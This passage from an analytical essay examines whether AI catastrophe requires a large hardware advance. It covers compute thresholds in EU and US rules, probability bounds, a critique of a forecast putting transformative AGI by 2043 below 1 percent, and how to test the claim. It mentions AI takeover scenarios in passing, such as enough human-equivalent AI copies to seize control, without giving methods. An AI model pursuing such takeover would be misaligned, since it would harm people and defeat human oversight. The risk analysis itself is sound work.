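|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | Model probably counts as general-purpose |
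| MIRI researchers' proposal | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | Disclosure and incident reports |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban |

The compute thresholds in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and one is below the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds every threshold in the table except the highest.

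### A first filter

Most supporters of compute thresholds in regulation don't mean these numbers as estimates of where danger begins, though a believer in the hardware precondition might read them that way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk", but one that developers can measure easily and predict before there is a finished model to test. It recommends using compute as an initial filter to choose which models to examine more closely. Tests of what a model can do should then decide which safety measures it needs.

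Some would prefer that regulators limit the risk itself, as they do in some other industries. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. Estimates of AI risk are still far too unreliable for a rule like that. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes compute as the common first measure for identifying models that need further oversight.

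The AI Act follows this approach. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model isn't dangerous, and the Commission can accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

State laws are closer to treating the threshold as an exemption. An earlier version of SB 53 covered some smaller models, but legislators removed them "to address opposition concerns", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. That reason is political and doesn't mean legislators had found the smaller models safe.

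### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithmic efficiency rises. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that needs a training run at California's threshold today would need only a run at the EU's lower threshold in about two years. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model, which matched one setting of GPT-5 on a general index, would pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold only if its main training run used more than about 60 trillion tokens. Growing budgets cause the opposite problem, because more developers pass a fixed threshold each year, including some whose models are well behind the best, and regulators have more models to examine.

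The thresholds in these laws also count only training compute. A developer can get better results from a model just below the threshold by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once. The separate limit on running compute in *Keep the Future Human* is one response to this. But if an AI that matches one person needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a limit of 10²⁰ would still allow 100,000 human-equivalents, which one of Cannell's critics seemed to think might be enough for a takeover.

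Specialized models are another gap. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't apply to one that only transcribes speech, for example, even if it exceeds the compute threshold (Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*). That exemption is sensible for transcription but less reassuring for a narrow model with a dangerous specialty. Raman and colleagues warn that focusing on the most advanced capabilities can distract from smaller, specialized tools that might do significant harm. They also note that compute has no standard measure, so two developers might report different totals for the same work.

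One reply is that governments can change the thresholds. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, and the European Commission's *Article 51* lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. California has less flexibility because legislators also struck out a provision letting the attorney general make certain adjustments by regulation.

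It isn't clear whether the EU's threshold should rise or fall. Under the Act, it should "reflect the state of the art", and its purpose is to identify models that match the most advanced ones, so it seems that it should rise as the best models improve. But if a certain ability is dangerous in itself, better software is a reason to lower the threshold, because smaller training runs can then produce that ability. The Commission raised its other threshold, the one for general-purpose models, from 10²² FLOP in the draft to 10²³.

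The stronger reply is that regulators can use compute thresholds alongside capability tests. Testers can identify a dangerous model however little compute went into it, and they can give the model plenty of time to reason. This answers much of the criticism for models that regulators know about. It helps less with models they don't know about, which compute thresholds are supposed to help them find.

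How serious this gap is depends on how the first dangerous AI is built. In the slower version of Byrnes's scenario, an early system takes about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That exceeds every threshold now in force, so a developer that planned to sell the system in Europe would have to notify the Commission. In Byrnes's own version, the training run uses only a fifth of the compute set by the lowest threshold in the table. A small company could do such a run without having to report it under these rules.

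## How much probability the precondition can support

Someone can find the hardware precondition reassuring without being certain of it. But how much it lowers their estimate of the risk depends on how close to certain they are, and being fairly sure doesn't lower it very much.

### The bound

Let q be the probability someone gives to the claim that a catastrophe requires a large hardware advance. Let d be the chance of a catastrophe over some period, such as the next 20 years, if the advance isn't necessary and doesn't happen. If the advance is necessary and doesn't happen, there is no catastrophe. So:

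risk without the advance = q × 0 + (1 − q) × d = (1 − q) × d

Since d can't exceed 100 percent, the risk is at most 1 − q. The table shows this maximum and the risk for two example values of d.

| q | Maximum risk | Risk if d is 20% | Risk if d is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.005% |

Someone who is 90 percent sure of the precondition and thinks d is 20 percent should still expect a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is 160 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. To get the risk below one in 1,000, they would have to be more than 99.5 percent sure of the precondition.

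Raising confidence in the precondition from 0 to 90 percent divides the risk by ten, and the next 9.9 points, to 99.9 percent, divide it by another hundred. Each point removes the same absolute amount of risk, but calling the remaining risk negligible relies almost entirely on the last few points, which are the hardest to justify.

Nobody has the statistics needed to calculate d. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' judgment, because doing nothing is itself one of the options. The paper also considers "Pascal's mugging", the worry that if tiny probabilities matter, a big enough imagined disaster could rule out almost any action. It answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That is true of the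 2 percent above, but much less true of the one in 20,000 in the bottom right corner of the table.

The formula assumes that q is the same whether or not the advance happens, which might be wrong. If developers found that they needed much better hardware, they would try harder to get it, so a long period without an advance would be some evidence that they didn't need one. Suppose q is 90 percent, and the chance of 20 years without an advance is 40 percent if the advance is necessary and 80 percent if it isn't. Then the probability that it is necessary, given that none comes, is:

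(0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 82 percent

The maximum risk is then 18 percent instead of 10.

The formula also assumes that people know whether the advance has happened. Suppose q is 99 percent, d is 20 percent, the risk after an advance is also 20 percent, and there is a 2 percent chance that an advance has already happened unnoticed. Someone who has seen no advance should then put the risk at about 0.6 percent, three times the figure in the table.

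### What happens to the bound after an advance

Once the advance has happened, q no longer limits the risk. If c is the chance of a catastrophe after an advance that was necessary, and d now stands for the chance after one that wasn't, then:

risk after the advance = q × c + (1 − q) × d

If c and d are both 20 percent, the risk is 20 percent whatever q is. Someone whose q is 99.9 percent would have to raise their estimate a thousandfold, from 0.02 percent to 20 percent, when they learned of the advance.

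The precondition makes the risk look small only until the advance happens. Suppose q is 99 percent and there is an even chance of an advance in the next 20 years. If the risk is 20 percent with the advance and 0.2 percent without it, the overall risk is 0.5 × 20 percent + 0.5 × 0.2 percent, or 10.1 percent.

Whether the necessary hardware advance has already happened depends on how large it must be. If someone thought in 2023 that a tenfold increase in AI hardware would be enough, that increase has now happened, so the precondition no longer limits the probability they can assign to catastrophe.

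### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), is the most detailed attempt to turn doubts about hardware into a probability. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, when Allyn-Feuer was director of AI product at the drug company GSK and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It sets the limit at $25 an hour, including robot bodies and a share of the training cost, and requires the AI to be in use on a large scale by 2043. The paper lists ten things that would have to happen, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities.

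| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
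| War doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% | 0.4% |

From this they conclude that the basic problems of AI safety are "not going to press down on us within the next twenty years". They also suggest that AGI would need huge and highly visible investments, which could help people identify dangerous work. This suggestion is close to premise 5.

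But the 0.4 percent estimate doesn't cover every kind of AI catastrophe, so even if it's right, it isn't an upper limit on the risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that the contest's judges were worried about AIs doing ordinary work in bulk. They say that a superintelligence might instead destroy humanity in a single attack, in which case it wouldn't matter how much the AI cost to run or whether it could do ordinary jobs.

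### Where the 16 and 46 percent come from

The cost step has by far the lowest probability, mainly because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. About three of the extra orders of magnitude come from a study by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to predict the behavior of one real neuron. Another two come from the argument that a neuron computes whether to fire perhaps 100 times a second, even though it fires only about once.

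At $2.50 an hour for each H100, an AI with these requirements would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run in 2023. The cost therefore has to fall by about five orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected better chips to account for one or two of those. They put the chance of a tenfold improvement in computing per dollar at 50 percent, a hundredfold improvement at 40 percent, anything better at 8 percent, and no improvement at 2 percent.

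The rest would have to come from an AI that needs much less computing than a brain. The estimate uses ten levels of computing need, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less to 10²⁵ or more, and gives each a 10 percent chance. With tenfold better chips (a 50 percent chance), only an AI at the lowest level would be cheap enough, which contributes 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent. With hundredfold better chips (a 40 percent chance), an AI at either of the two lowest levels would be cheap enough, which contributes 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent. The rarer cases bring the total to about 16 percent.

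This method is coarse because the total leaves out several combinations that come to almost exactly $25 an hour. Including them would raise the total to about 25 percent.

The 46 percent figure assumes that AI would do a tenth of the world's paid work, or about a trillion hours a year. It is unclear how many silicon wafers this would take, with each holding about 50 of the large chips, so the calculation gives equal weight to seven possible numbers.

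| Wafers needed | Power needed | Chance of producing both |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 gigawatt | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 gigawatt | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 gigawatts | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 gigawatts | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 gigawatts | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 gigawatts | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 gigawatts | Under 1% |

The average is 46 percent. In 2022 the industry made about 2 million of the most advanced wafers, and Nvidia used only about 20,000 of those for its data-center chips, so production of these chips could grow a lot by taking capacity from phones and laptops. The larger amounts would need new factories, which take three to five years to build, and machines that only ASML makes.

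If their figure for the brain were right, it would be very good evidence for premise 3, because the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 could run only 50 to 500 brains' worth of computation. But Beniaguev and colleagues measured what it takes to imitate a neuron, which may be far more than it takes to do the neuron's useful work. Sanders conceded in the online discussion of the essay that it might also take many real synapses to imitate one artificial unit. He said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the cost step.

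### The critics and the replies

Several critics thought some of the steps were unnecessary. One pointed out that people learn most physical skills in ten years or less, so an AI that learned no faster would still have time before 2043. Developers can also train thousands of copies in parallel. Sanders replied that learning from the real world can be slow even with many copies. Self-driving cars had needed longer than teenagers to learn to drive, despite billions of dollars of investment, so he couldn't treat fast learning as certain.

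The same critic objected that success in one area can make up for failure in another. A better algorithm needs fewer chips, for example, and a smarter AI can work with cruder robots. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by counting only the cases where every number is above its own average. This gives 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, when the answer should be 50 percent.

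Sanders answered that the essay multiplies conditional probabilities, which take account of connections between the steps. That doesn't really answer the objection, because multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the chance that all the steps succeed, and AGI might arrive even if one of them fails. The essay does allow better software to make up for worse chips within the cost step, as the critic acknowledged, but it doesn't allow similar trade-offs between most of the other steps.

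Another commenter accused the essay of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, multiplies moderate probabilities for each into a tiny one, and overlooks other ways the outcome could happen. This method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that then happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves discuss a well-known case from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination because he had to survive six stages with a 50 percent chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first looked. If Trump's chance were 50 percent at the first stage and 80 percent at each later one, his overall chance would be 16 percent.

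Businesses multiply the probabilities of successive stages to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and one person in the discussion said this works fairly well. But a business can measure the proportion of visitors who get through each stage, and nobody can do that for AGI.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they avoided the fallacy by choosing general steps that don't depend on a particular algorithm. They admit to one strong assumption, that AGI will run on silicon transistors, and give less than a 1 percent chance that something better replaces these in time. They also applied the method to the year 2100 and got 41 percent, mainly by raising the probability of the cost step to 75 percent and that of the chip production step to 99 percent, and by dropping the requirement to learn faster than people. The 2100 result shows that the method can produce high probabilities,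 but not that the estimate for 2043 is right.

The best objection is that five of the ten steps cover events that could delay AGI, and none cover events that could speed it up. A critic suggested three events that could speed it up: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5 percent chance of putting the world on course for AGI by 2043, the estimate rises from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. At 1 percent each, it is still over 3 percent. The authors replied that they hadn't explicitly given any probability to such events, and that it would be "very reasonable" to do so.

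Critics also noted that some of the probabilities didn't seem to account for earlier steps. The 30 percent chance that war prevents AGI comes mostly from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips. But by that step the calculation already assumes a massive expansion of chip production, which might well have spread to other countries. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might have given too much weight to where factories are now. The 10 percent chance of a depression has a similar problem, since it is close to the historical rate even though the calculation assumes AI is making enormous economic progress.

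### The same calculation with other inputs

Getting above 10 percent is easier than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predict when they invite readers to substitute their own numbers. If the ten levels of computing are centered on Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, with the spread and the chip forecast unchanged, the probability of the cost step rises from 16 percent to about 66 percent. The next table starts with that change and then removes steps that a catastrophe might not require. Each row includes the changes above it.

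| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.4% |
| Brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.6% |
| No need to learn faster than people | 4.1% |
| No need for robots | 6.8% |
| No need for more chips and power | 15% |
| No delays from regulation, AI, war, pandemics or depression | 39% |

The last row overstates the chance of progress, because some of those delays could easily happen. Removing the robots is also debatable, since an AI without them would depend on people to keep its machines running. On the other hand, the table keeps the original 60 percent for algorithms and adds nothing for events that speed up progress. The results are also probabilities that a certain kind of AI will arrive, and a catastrophe might never follow. But like the 0.3 percent from 2010, the original estimate depends too heavily on doubtful inputs to justify a q anywhere near 99 percent.

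The essay also cites Anthropic's 2023 valuation of about $4 billion as decent evidence that informed people didn't expect AGI by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that investors would value the company at about $10 trillion, more than a thousand times as much, if they thought it had a 10 percent chance of capturing a tenth of AGI's value for ten years. The two were more cautious about public markets, which had poorly predicted the effects of computers, the internet and cell phones. Private investors could be wrong in the same way, and a 2023 valuation can't reflect anything they have learned since.

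### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can also go wrong in ways that its authors never considered. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

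P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader gives only a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens, so the reader's estimate should be about 1,000 times as high as the report's.

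Serious flaws are probably more common than that. A statistical study estimated that medical journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

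Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety paper put the risk from an American accelerator at less than two in a billion per year. The calculation took around 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. Two researchers noticed a gap in the safety argument after the accelerator had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth having survived so far, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. When the researchers corrected for this, their estimate of the risk was still tiny.

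*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about evidence in court. After mentioning a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, it asks how likely such an estimate is to be flawed.

The same reasoning applies to q. Let s be the chance that the argument for the precondition is sound. If the argument supports a q of 99.9 percent, and q would be 50 percent without it, then:

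q = s × 99.9 percent + (1 − s) × 50 percent

| Chance that the argument is sound | q | Maximum risk without the advance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 90% | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.85% | 0.15% |

Even if a sound argument would prove the precondition completely, a q of 99.9 percent would need an s of at least 99.8 percent, so no more than one in 500 arguments that looked this good could be flawed. Forecasts about AI have not been that reliable. Cotra's report was unusually careful, but it still assumed a rate of algorithmic progress that was far too low.

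To estimate s, Ord and colleagues suggest assessing an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. For an argument based on the brain, the theory might be that neurons do most of their computing through spikes, and the model might be a count of synapses and firing rates. If the theory has a 90 percent chance of being adequate, the model has a 90 percent chance of being adequate given the theory, and the calculations have a 99 percent chance of being correct, then s is about 80 percent and q is about 90 percent.

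When an estimate of the risk is already close to zero, correcting a flaw in the argument behind it will almost always raise it. With higher estimates, the flaw could often just as well have made the risk look too high. A flaw therefore matters much less to someone whose q is 60 percent, since the truth could lie on either side.

Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. AI is different because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues also admit that their own argument might be flawed, but even if there were a 90 percent chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the one in a billion from their example would still rise to about one in ten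 million.

A defender of the precondition can raise s by finding independent arguments for it. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 percent. But the arguments by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by Carlsmith, and by Cotra aren't fully independent, because they all start from the brain. If the brain is a poor guide to what AI needs, all three could be wrong at once.

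### Whether anyone can test the precondition

People can test some of what the precondition implies well before any catastrophe, provided that its defenders say how large a hardware advance they mean. The most direct test would be to wait and see whether a catastrophe happens without such an advance, but the result would come too late to serve as a warning.

If defenders of the claim don't say how large the advance must be, nobody can test it. When hardware grows without a catastrophe, they can say that the necessary advance is still to come, and if a catastrophe does happen, they can say that the growth just before it was that advance. A version with a number, such as "no AI can take control until the world has 100 times as much AI hardware as in 2026", is hard to test but not impossible, because it implies things about less dangerous AI that researchers can check. Ord and colleagues recommend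 testing theories about other rare disasters in the same way, by seeing whether they correctly predict smaller and more common ones.

| Observation | Effect on q |
|---|---|
| Abilities that no AI had before keep appearing only in the largest training runs | Raises it |
| AI progress nearly stops when developers can't get more chips | Raises it |
| Simulated worms behave like real ones only if the simulation includes the chemistry inside each neuron | Raises it slightly |
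| An important new ability first appears in a fairly small training run | Lowers it |
| AI researchers keep making large improvements on a fixed stock of chips | Lowers it a lot |
| An AI does a scientist's whole job on a few ordinary chips | Lowers it a lot |

Self-driving cars provide a weak test of the brain estimate in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay. If driving takes 1 percent of a brain that performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, a car should need at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. One critic noted that self-driving cars use closer to 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument, but replied that the cars were still worse than people at learning new routes and handling unusual situations. He also said that his method would have allowed for anything from 10¹⁴ to 10²³ FLOP/s, which put the actual figure at the bottom of the range. But that range spans nine orders of magnitude, so it is very hard to contradict.

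He did better when he listed in advance what would change his mind. If self-driving cars could quickly learn the signs and rules of new countries by 2030, he would take that as strong evidence that AGI is closer than he thinks. If they still struggled with crowded parking lots, he would take it as evidence that AGI is further away.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in q after an observation. Suppose q is 90 percent, so the odds that the advance is necessary are 9 to 1. Researchers agree on a list of abilities that no AI has yet, and then a model gains one of them with less than a tenth of the largest training run's compute. Suppose this had a 20 percent chance of happening if the advance is necessary, and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. Then:

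new odds = 9 × (0.2 ÷ 0.6) = 3 to 1

So q falls to 75 percent, and with d at 20 percent, the risk without the advance rises from 2 percent to 5 percent. If no model has done it by the deadline, the odds become 9 × (0.8 ÷ 0.4), or 18 to 1, so q rises to about 95 percent and the risk falls to about 1 percent. A fair test must be able to move q in either direction, and people must choose the probabilities before they know the result.

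Years without a catastrophe are much weaker evidence. If the advance isn't necessary and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, there is still an 82 percent chance that ten years pass without one. Observing those ten years would therefore raise q from 90 percent to only about 92 percent.

For someone who starts out 99.9 percent sure, the surprising small model would lower q only to 99.7 percent, and three independent surprises of that strength would lower it to about 97 percent. Changing their mind this slowly is right if they had good reasons for being so sure, but otherwise they will go on feeling safe long after the evidence should have worried them.
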